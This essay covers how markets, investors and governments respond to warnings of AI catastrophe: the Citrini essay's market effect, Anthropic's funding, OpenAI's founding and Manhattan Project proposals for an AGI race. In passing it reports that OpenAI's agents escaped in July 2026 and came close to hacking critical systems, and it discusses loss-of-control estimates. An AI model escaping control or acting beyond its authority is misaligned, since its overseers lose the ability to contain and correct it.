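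If many investors feared extinction, they would be less willing to lend for long periods, and long-term interest rates would rise. A perceived risk of 1% a year would raise them by roughly one percentage point. Long-term rates are a better sign of this fear than any AI company's share price, but still not a good one, because they also rise when investors expect inflation, heavy government borrowing or the rapid growth that successful AI might bring.

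Investors can't hedge against human extinction. They normally protect themselves against a danger by buying an investment that pays when their others lose. An airline's shareholders can buy oil, for example, because a rise in the oil price hurts airlines. But after extinction, nobody would be left to make or collect the payment. Axios also concluded that existential risk is hard to hedge.

An investor who expects a warning to frighten the market, or to make a government halt AI development, could sell borrowed AI shares and buy them back for less if the price falls. This bet pays only if people survive, so it is a bet on how the public and officials will respond to the warning. Warnings could therefore affect share prices through the regulation they might cause, even if no investor accounts for the risk of extinction.

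The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors should affect share prices more than the risk of extinction, but prices will still understate the harm. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, further deaths or damage don't add to their losses. Anthropic itself says insurers might not be able to cover the rest. A permanent loss of human control is even harder to price, since no one knows whether shares or property would have any value afterwards.

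The account above assumes a cool-headed investor. Real investors may ignore the warnings because they find them absurd, haven't read them, or expect to sell before anything goes wrong, and their purchases look the same in each case.

### A warning that did move prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on how successful AI wrecked the economy. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

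In the scenario, companies replace white-collar workers with AI and profits rise. The laid-off workers spend less, and the growth in output never reaches most households. AI agents also undercut middlemen. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* describes the main example, the food delivery company DoorDash, whose drivers leave for dozens of cheap rivals that programmers have built in weeks with AI. The danger is that AI does its owners' work too well, and nobody dies of AI or loses control of it, so the scenario was not a catastrophe warning.

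When markets opened on Monday, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1%, the Dow Jones fell 1.7% and the Nasdaq fell 1.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM lost 13%, that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and that many of the companies named in the essay also did badly. IBM fell about 12 percentage points more than the S&P 500, and each of the three software firms fell more than 8 points more.

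The essay did not cause all of these losses. President Trump had just moved to raise global tariffs to 15%. Anthropic had also announced new abilities for Claude Code, its programming tool, which hurt IBM and Microsoft, according to *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026). Subtracting the market's movement removes much of the effect of tariffs, which affect most companies. It doesn't separate the essay's effect from that of the Claude Code announcement, because both were bad news for software firms on the same day. The announcement may explain more of IBM's fall than the essay does.

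Investors had also been selling these shares for weeks. On 12 February, ten days before the essay, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies they expected to lose from AI (Choe (2026), *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). It fell less on 23 February. Citrini's essay also followed one from earlier that month, viewed 85 million times on X, in which the AI executive Matt Shumer urged white-collar workers to be afraid (Fortune (2026)).

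A careful estimate of the essay's effect would compare the companies it named with similar companies it left out. If the essay mattered, the named companies' shares should have fallen further, even after allowing for how exposed each company was to Claude Code. Until someone does this, the evidence supports at most the claim that the essay added to a fall already under way. Krugman judged that it "may have played a role", and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this was perhaps the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

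Krugman also pointed out that the essay contained no new facts, so in theory it should not have affected prices. He thought tariffs and a possible attack on Iran had already put investors on edge, and compared them to the anxious Americans who panicked over a radio play about a Martian invasion in 1938. Or many investors may already have had doubts about software companies, and learned from the essay's popularity that others did too. Either way, if a vivid essay without news can help move the market, the familiarity of extinction warnings doesn't fully explain why investors disregard them.

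What each warning threatens explains more of the difference. Suppose a software company's share would be worth $100 without AI, and AI has a 10% chance of making it worthless. The share should now cost about $90, while the price of a government bond is unchanged. An investor who thinks the chance is higher than 10% can sell the share, buy the bond and live to benefit. The chance of extinction lowers both prices alike, so switching from the share to the bond gains nothing.

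When customers leave a software firm for an AI tool, their money goes to the company that makes the tool, so an investor who believed Citrini's essay had reason to buy shares in AI companies as well as sell shares in software firms. In the essay's scenario, the owners of computing power grow rich while wages collapse. Krugman rejected the forecast of a wider crisis, arguing that cheaper services would leave customers with more to spend, but he accepted that AI might be very disruptive for particular businesses.

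Experts doubted that even these losses would be large. Within days of the fall, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal that, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), accused the essay of ignoring basic economics. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports how a panel of finance experts answered a related question, whether an AI-driven boom in productivity would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain. One panellist, Anil Kashyap, thought the essay assumed that large organisations would change far faster than is plausible.

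The panel answered a question about the profits of an identifiable type of company over five years. Investors can revise such an estimate as companies report their earnings, and those who judge it well make money from those who don't. Nobody can make money by being right about extinction, so investors have much less reason to form a careful view of it.

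## Whether warnings of catastrophe attract money to AI

Investors may ignore the danger in a warning and still conclude from it that AI is powerful enough to be worth buying. Critics of the industry often argue that this is the purpose of the warnings, but their argument usually combines three separate claims: that companies warn in order to sell, that warnings raise investment whatever the speaker intended, and that warnings led particular people to found or fund AI companies.

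Any of these claims could be true without the others. A sincere warning could still bring in investors, for example. To show that companies warn in order to sell, critics would need evidence of what executives intended, such as private messages or warnings that multiply when a company needs money. To show that warnings raise investment, they would need an estimate of what investors would have put in without them. To show that a warning led someone to start an AI company, they would need records from the time and some reason to think the person wouldn't have started it anyway.

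### Whether companies warn in order to sell

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Amodei's January 2026 essay "a pitch deck too". It argues that if AI is the most consequential technology in history, investors will want to own it, that a company gains an advantage over competitors by presenting itself as the responsible one, and that warning that China is catching up makes a funding round feel patriotic. The article also considers Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, too modest for someone who believes that AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two. It does not call him a hypocrite, because it thinks a company that stopped developing AI would lose staff to competitors and face lawsuits from its investors, while China carried on.

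Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the warnings bring AI companies a different benefit, weaker regulation. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, and compares AI executives with the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953. The tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, talk about a huge future danger, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few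 months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

This sequence is suggestive, but the companies had good reason to lobby against the Act whether or not anyone was talking about extinction. Kayser-Bril has no document showing that they planned the diversion, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that headlines about extinction distract the public from immediate harms, although legislators may react differently.

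Some critics think warnings can promote AI even without a bad motive. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and presents them as a threat. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the word with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns of its power over minds repeats the sales pitch for free. Vice later discussed the idea alongside fears of AI that fires nuclear weapons. Writing in Undark in 2023, the law professor Ryan Calo thought that most signers of the extinction statement were genuinely concerned, but also that "Doomsaying is great marketing". He argued that businesses and schools would worry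 about being left behind, and US policymakers about losing to China.

The charge of criti-hype holds only if the claims are inflated, which was easier to argue in 2021 or 2023 than it is now. Calo saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fell far short of that, but it makes warnings about such systems harder to dismiss as sales claims recast as criticism.

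The most common reply to the critics is that many of the people who warn have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Coxon gave up unvested shares in Anthropic. According to The State of AI, Coxon wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt". His warning led David Sacks to call for a pause in Anthropic's share sale, which the company's marketers would not have wanted. This reply defends Hinton and Coxon, but it is little help in judging the motives of chief executives.

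Many of the executives with the most AI to sell have played down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the same year that he had never worried about the technology. If warnings reliably helped sell AI, these three would have had a strong incentive to issue them. They could have let others issue the warnings and shared the benefit, but then warnings would be a poor strategy for the companies that issue them.

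Companies have also opposed rules that their warnings seem to call for. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have set binding safety requirements for AI, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic, which warns the most, was not one of the three. The lobbying doesn't fit well with the view that companies want heavy regulation in order to shut out smaller competitors. The bill is also a problem for Kayser-Bril's argument, because if the talk of catastrophe was meant to keep regulators away, it encouraged the kind of law the companies then had to fight. The lobbying isn't evidence that the warnings were sincere, though, since an executive who feared extinction might be expected to welcome binding rules.

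Altman's statements can be read either way. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, with OpenAI one of the most valuable start-ups in the world, he said that he didn't think humans would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. He may have used the danger to recruit idealists and dropped it once he had customers, or changed his mind, or given way to nervous lawyers and investors. Whatever the reason, he warned less as his company raised more, the opposite of what we would expect if he used warnings to attract capital. When he returned to the subject in September 2026, he said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

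Warnings from company chiefs probably have some marketing value, and the chiefs presumably know it. But nobody has produced a private message in which one of them gives marketing as the reason for a warning.

### The $30 billion that followed an essay

On 12 February 2026, 17 days after Amodei published his essay, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. The New Republic writes that this "is not coincidental", but most of the deal was in place before the essay came out, so the timing is weak evidence that the essay persuaded investors.

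| Date in 2026 | Amount | Value of the company before the new money |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | $10 billion sought | $350 billion |
| 26 January | *Amodei publishes the essay* | |
| 28 January | About $20 billion sought | Roughly $350 billion |
| 4 February | Possibly over $20 billion | $350 billion |
| 12 February | $30 billion raised | $350 billion |

On 7 January, 19 days before the essay appeared, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue planned to lead the round, which they later did. GIC had also made a significant investment in Anthropic's previous round (GIC, 2026), so it had decided to back the company before the essay appeared.

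The final announcement valued Anthropic at $380 billion including the new money, so the value that investors put on the existing business was the same as in January:

$380 billion − $30 billion = $350 billion

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) gives the same figure for early February, so nobody paid a higher price after reading the essay. The unchanged price doesn't rule out an effect, though, because the parties to a private deal usually agree on a price early and keep to it.

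The amount tripled, so the essay could in principle have brought in more buyers. But according to eWeek's *Anthropic Poised for $20B Funding Round* (2026), one investor put demand at five to six times the original goal, or $50 billion to $60 billion, only two days after the essay came out. Large funds don't commit such sums that quickly. The later increase from $20 billion to $30 billion is harder to date. Part of it may be accounting, because Microsoft and Nvidia had earlier promised up to $15 billion between them, and the final total included some of that money.

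Anthropic's sales explain the demand much better. Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $14 billion, and said that this figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At exactly tenfold a year, the growth between the essay and the announcement would have been:

10^(17 ÷ 365) − 1 ≈ 11%

Over the 36 days from the first Bloomberg report to the announcement, it would have been about 25%. Sales of Claude Code, the programming tool, had more than doubled since the start of the year. The business was growing so fast that almost any event in January would have come shortly before good news for investors. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) also reported the round alongside exponential growth in demand for the company's products, at a time of shaky markets and worries about AI spending.

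The investors' own explanations support the same conclusion. Coatue's founder, Philippe Laffont, praised Anthropic's focus on coding agents and business customers. GIC's Choo Yong Cheen said the company was setting a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale", which gives some support to Kahn's view that safety work helps to sell the product. Both remarks come from Anthropic's press release, where no investor would have given the risk of catastrophe as a reason to invest. The unnamed backers described by eWeek could be more candid, and they liked the company's stable leadership and the popularity of Claude Code.

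Warnings could still attract money more slowly. Amodei had given similar warnings for years, and by early 2024 he had raised $7.3 billion while saying openly that AI might destroy humanity, according to Axios. A long reputation for taking the danger seriously could have drawn investors and staff even if no single essay made a difference. This is hard to test by comparing companies that warn with companies that don't. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release while Huang dismissed the danger, so a company can attract investors without warnings from its chief executive. But if other people's warnings convinced investors that AI was powerful, Nvidia would have gained from them too, and the comparison would miss the effect.

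Researchers would learn more from deals whose terms the parties set just after an unexpected warning, or from the memos in which investment firms argue for and against a purchase. A firm that believed the warnings made AI more valuable would probably have written that in its memos.

### Investors who were afraid of AI

There is much better evidence that warnings led particular people to invest in AI, because some of them say so. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and Anthropic because he believed the technology was a threat, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer them towards safety, and said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

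Tallinn's plan makes sense only if he took the place of an indifferent investor, because then the company grew no faster and gained an owner who worried about extinction. If nobody else would have invested, he helped to build the thing he feared. DeepMind's history suggests some of both. *Book review*, an essay about *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, says that Peter Thiel backed it in 2010 partly because doing so was contrarian, and had given up on further investment by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. That implies that other investors were interested. Yet DeepMind was short enough of money to sell itself to Google in 2014. Tallinn's fund had ended up with only about 1% of the company, too little to have made much difference either way. He has since concluded that the plan failed.

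Musk also invested in DeepMind before the sale. He said in 2014 that he wasn't looking for a return and wanted to "keep an eye on" AI, and Fortune (2017) attributes the investment to his worry about machines turning on their creators. But neither man gave DeepMind's founders the idea of building AGI. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, the founders were already looking for money when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, helped introduce them to their first funder. Without the warnings, DeepMind might have started later or with less money, and Google would still have had its own AI researchers.

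### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI is the strongest case, because its founders discussed their reasons privately at the time. In October 2014 Musk called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to "summoning the demon", in remarks reproduced by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He also suggested national or international oversight. Altman published his own warning in February 2015.

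On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk about AI. The email was later disclosed in court and printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world, and thought he could get many of the top 50 or so researchers to work on it for pay like that of a start-up. Musk replied about two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

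Altman starts from a danger, decides that restraint won't work and ends with a plan to win a race, though against a company rather than a country. In November, the month before OpenAI announced itself, he also told Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to emails that OpenAI has published.

These messages are better evidence of motive than any speech, since Altman had no customers or shareholders to impress. But he had reason to impress Musk, who was rich and known to fear both AI and Google's lead in it. A proposal built around those fears was also the one most likely to get Musk's money.

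Musk gave his own account much later, telling a jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). He also testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its original mission, so he had a reason to stress how much that mission had been about safety. But his account broadly matches the evidence filed before the trial, which described an agreement with Altman to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

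By 2017 the founders themselves had come to fear a rival. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They objected, however, that Musk's terms would let Musk become a dictator instead. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions.

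Without the warnings, Musk probably would not have paid for a non-profit, since fear was his stated reason for investing in AI at all. Altman is harder to judge. In June 2015 he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he evidently saw the opportunity as well. Sutskever was already a leading AI researcher at Google and would presumably have carried on there. OpenAI looks like a real example of an attention hazard, in which a warning helped to create another competitor. The emails don't show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result.

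### Anthropic and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 after disagreeing with Altman about its direction and the strength of its safeguards, eWeek reports, and co-founded Anthropic the following year. Had he never worried about catastrophe, he would almost certainly have kept building AI, perhaps at OpenAI. His concern about safety seems to have determined where he built it. That concern also created a competitor to OpenAI that could raise money from people who shared it, such as Tallinn.

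On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote in a post that Yudkowsky, who warns of AGI catastrophe, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when few took the idea seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the post.

Altman's post is a first-hand account by an OpenAI founder, and other evidence supports the part about DeepMind. But he was writing about one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, and it suited him to suggest that Yudkowsky shared the responsibility. Altman's 2015 email to Musk doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, which may have influenced them at least as much. Nobody could measure whether Yudkowsky sped up AGI more than anyone else, and the chip designers and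 researchers who made large models possible have a better claim to having done so.

Some people who accept that the warnings sped up AI development still think they were worth giving. They argue that if AGI is possible, someone will build it for profit sooner or later, and it is better that the builders have heard the case for caution. Tallinn invested for much the same reason. He now complains that people in the industry worry in private but publicly avoid "any steps that would address the issue".

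## The Manhattan Project and other nuclear analogies

Altman reasoned in 2015 that if someone was bound to build AGI, it should not be Google. From 2024 several people in and around the US government made the same argument about China, and most of them compared the task to the Manhattan Project, the secret US wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over more than fifty others, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials.

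People who make the comparison draw on two different parts of nuclear history.

| | The Manhattan Project | Nuclear arms control |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | One weapon that decides a war | A danger to every country, including its owners |
| The rival | Close to building the same weapon | Afraid of the same disaster, and open to a deal |
| The state's job | Pay for a crash programme and keep it secret | Sign treaties and let inspectors check them |
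| Success | Having the weapon first | Nobody uses it and few others get it |

An official who hears only that AI could kill everyone doesn't yet know what to do about it. Comparing AI today to the bomb in 1942 implies that an enemy is close behind and that the government should pay for a secret programme. A comparison with the bomb in 1968, when countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, implies a need for inspectors and negotiations. Both comparisons have a basis in history, since the US built the bomb first, lost its monopoly when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and then spent decades negotiating limits with the Soviets.

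### The proposals for a state project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". In the chapter summaries on his website, For Our Posterity, he described control of AI much smarter than people as "an unsolved technical problem", and wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

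He expected superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He thought private companies could not keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. He also argued that a government project would be safer, because competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, while a government project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to slow down.

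Aschenbrenner treated the danger as a reason to win the race with China, but his own example shows how fragile that reasoning is. He imagined officials who see ambiguous signs that the next model might go wrong and consider waiting three months, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He did not say what they should do, and he admitted he wasn't confident a government would cope.

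Aschenbrenner drew on both the Manhattan Project and later arms control. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the bomb early and drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to the president, but officials gave the first researchers only $6,000 and didn't begin a full programme until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to respond to AGI in the same way, slowly at first and then suddenly. Afterwards, he proposed, the US would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack, and other countries would give up their own projects. But by the time of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries had the bomb and the Soviet Union could destroy the US, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan has one country or alliance setting terms for everyone else.

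He presented all this mainly as a forecast, but officials who believe such a forecast may act on it, and he also wrote that if the project was inevitable, it should start early. He thought AI that hacked critical systems by itself might shock the government into acting. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to doing this in July 2026, yet that November Anthropic was still free to sell its shares to the public.

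Five months after the essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the comparison in an official recommendation. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defence would give AI equipment a rating that made the project a national priority.

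The commission's evidence doesn't show that China was close behind the US. The commission judged that the US led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that each country had some advantages in data. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and a remark by Alibaba's chairman that they trailed American AI developers by at least two years. Some analysts, however, thought two Chinese models matched GPT-4 on certain measures. The chapter's evidence is also about AI in general rather than AGI in particular. Critics soon pointed out that the report, nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where it recommends building it.

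One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, nonetheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Another, Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the project to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that he had urged them to assume China would surprise them, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they thought. If a commission reasons like that, it can never treat a lack of evidence about China as a reason not to race.

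Axios also asked how the commissioners had weighed the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken's reply was mostly about which government should control it. He said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way.

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, addressed a memo to the president. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) contains more detailed plans than the commission's chapter. The think tank wanted several "Manhattan-styled" programmes to run in parallel, arguing that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did and that the country could afford more than one attempt. A general would lead one of them, a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. The National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or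 delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned into weapons. Officials who work to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons would also cover AGI.

The memo warns of dangers including AI-run cyberattacks, biological weapons and propaganda. In every case the danger comes from a rival using AGI or from AGI spreading to the wrong people. The think tank never raised the possibility that an American system might escape American control. It mentioned keeping AGI controllable only when it described the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as dedicated to safe and controllable systems.

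Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, took loss of control much more seriously and still favoured a race. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. They asked 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies how likely we would be to lose control of a superintelligence. Typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%, and researchers with a financial stake in the companies answered much like those without one. Twelve people from the Harrises' own network are too few to represent the field, but their answers show that the Harrises had heard the warning from people they trusted.

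Harris and Harris argued that a long US lead over China protects against whatever one fears most. They said it would let the US build a weapon before China does, allow time to develop ways of controlling runaway AI, and guard against tyranny by keeping the leading project under congressional oversight rather than Xi Jinping's control. They recommended that the US actively delay China's progress, then secure its own laboratories, and only then push ahead. Much of their plan for delaying China is redacted.

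They wanted leaders to be able to halt the project, and the country to be able to decide never to build superintelligence if it looked uncontrollable. They also hoped for chips with built-in monitoring that could verify compliance with an international agreement. But they wrote that "we can’t afford to let fear of failure hold us back" in a race with the Chinese Communist Party. These positions conflict because a halt is hardest to order when the rival seems close, and they expected a close race.

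President Trump issued the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* on 24 November 2025. It calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and describes the country as being in a race for AI dominance. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" that February, according to Gibbons. The programme itself differs from the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models to speed up research on problems such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology. Universities and companies are to take part, and officials are to look for chances to work with foreign scientists. The work depends on funding from Congress.

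The order does not mention AGI, superintelligence or losing control of AI. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission with the Apollo moon programme, so by invoking the Manhattan Project they may have meant little more than that the mission was big and urgent. This was the one proposal that became policy, and by then only the name and the rivalry remained from the original argument.

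### Replies from people who also want security

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute and opposes AGI, replied to the commission within days. Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race" and described the proposed project as a growing threat to US national security. With the second claim, he was telling security officials that the project would fail by their own standard, since a country doesn't make itself safer by being the first to build something it can't control.

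In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who all had close ties to the AI industry and the security establishment, made a different objection in their paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt was Google's chief executive, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. According to Outlook Business, they opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because it assumes that rivals would put up with "an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Omnicide means the killing of everyone. They thought a government that expected either outcome would sabotage the American effort before it succeeded.

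Schmidt also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had proposed its Manhattan-style programmes two months earlier. So one of the most prominent figures in American technology policy was linked to both sides of the argument. The claim that elites hear these warnings in terms of rivalry describes him accurately, but it doesn't predict which policy he would back.

Harris and Harris agreed with much of this. They expected each side to sabotage the other's projects, and warned that the race could escalate as far as nuclear war. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that the US should protect itself well and delay China first. The disagreement is about whether sabotage can be overcome. The wartime project doesn't help settle this, because Germany and Japan could not reach the American sites in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico. A modern AI data centre depends on imported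 parts, and everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that it uses too much electricity to hide.

The argument known as the Manhattan Trap goes further. Its proponents hold that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner permanent dominance, a rival would have a strong reason to start a war to prevent it. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and whoever runs the project could use it against their own country's institutions. Harris and Harris gave these same three fears as reasons for a lead. A related essay, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, uses the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy put the odds of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

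The trap argument is strong against anyone who believes AGI would bring permanent dominance. It is weaker against people who support racing because they expect a useful military edge, like better aircraft. They needn't think China would go to war over that. But they also have no reason to want a Manhattan Project, since countries don't usually set up crash programmes for gains of that size.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, considered American leadership in AGI vital but thought the Manhattan Project too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme as an effort involving the whole of society. Apollo was public and produced no weapon, so the comparison drops the secrecy and the military aim but keeps the race against a rival. It also doesn't address loss of control, a danger Apollo did not pose. An article in The National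 Interest (2025) argued that Americans had misread the Manhattan Project as a mad, state-funded dash, while China was applying its actual lessons.

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by specialists who disagreed about whether the greatest risk comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may not know how close anyone is. They also disagreed about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance between great powers or mainly put destructive abilities in many more hands. This second disagreement matters for the nuclear analogy because a treaty among a few governments would suit a threat to the balance between great powers but do little about the spread of destructive abilities.

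Some writers use the nuclear comparison to warn about American companies rather than a foreign rival. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman wrote in October 2026 that a weapon of mass destruction like AI could not be left to oligarchs. Like Aschenbrenner, he sees a larger role for the state, but he worries about what the owners of American companies could do to people's jobs and freedom. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful here because, just as the president alone can order a nuclear launch, a few chief executives decide when to release AI models that could eventually harm millions.

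### Whether there is one finish line

The Manhattan Project had a clear end point, because a test either produces a nuclear explosion or it doesn't. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, and said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an average lawyer or chemist would meet the first half of that definition but not the second, so Congress could not have known when its project was finished. The Special Competitive Studies Project described AGI as arriving in levels, which doesn't suggest a clear end point either.

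The best reason to expect one is that AI may speed up AI research. Aschenbrenner imagined a hundred million automated researchers making ten years of progress in one. If that is right, a short lead becomes a long one:

lead in ordinary years of research = lead in time × speed-up = 0.5 × 10 = 5 years

A country six months ahead when the acceleration began would soon have technology that its rival would otherwise have needed five more years to develop. That might be decisive. But the rival would get the same acceleration six months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then, presumably by disabling the rival's project. An American government unwilling to do that would gain much less from coming first.

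Keeping the lead also depends on preventing theft. Harris and Harris thought Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so that "there is no lead for us to lose". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models without government help. Stolen bomb designs saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to produce its own plutonium. A thief who copies a trained AI model has the finished product, though running it at scale takes many chips. This difference strengthens the case for government security at AI companies and weakens the case for a sprint, because a sprint would also fund China's progress.

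Companies also sell AI to the public. Gibbons cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose technology that its users can improve. A wartime programme with one customer could keep its work secret fairly easily. AI companies with large commercial businesses would have to give up revenue to do the same, or keep their best models for the state and sell weaker ones.

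### Whether China is racing

The original Manhattan Project was partly a race, because its scientists feared a German bomb. Germany had given up on building one quickly in 1942, but the Allies were not sure of this until late 1944. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had far fewer long-range missiles than the US. Both cases show that governments can spend years racing a competitor they have misjudged, though neither shows that the fear about China is wrong.

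China's leaders want to lead in AI. The commission traced this ambition to 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player, a shock that Chinese commentators compared to Sputnik. Two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It set a target of a trillion yuan for the industry, about $138 billion at the commission's exchange rate, which is a large but ordinary industrial goal. In 2024 the premier announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the rest of the economy. These steps suggest that China wants to use AI widely.

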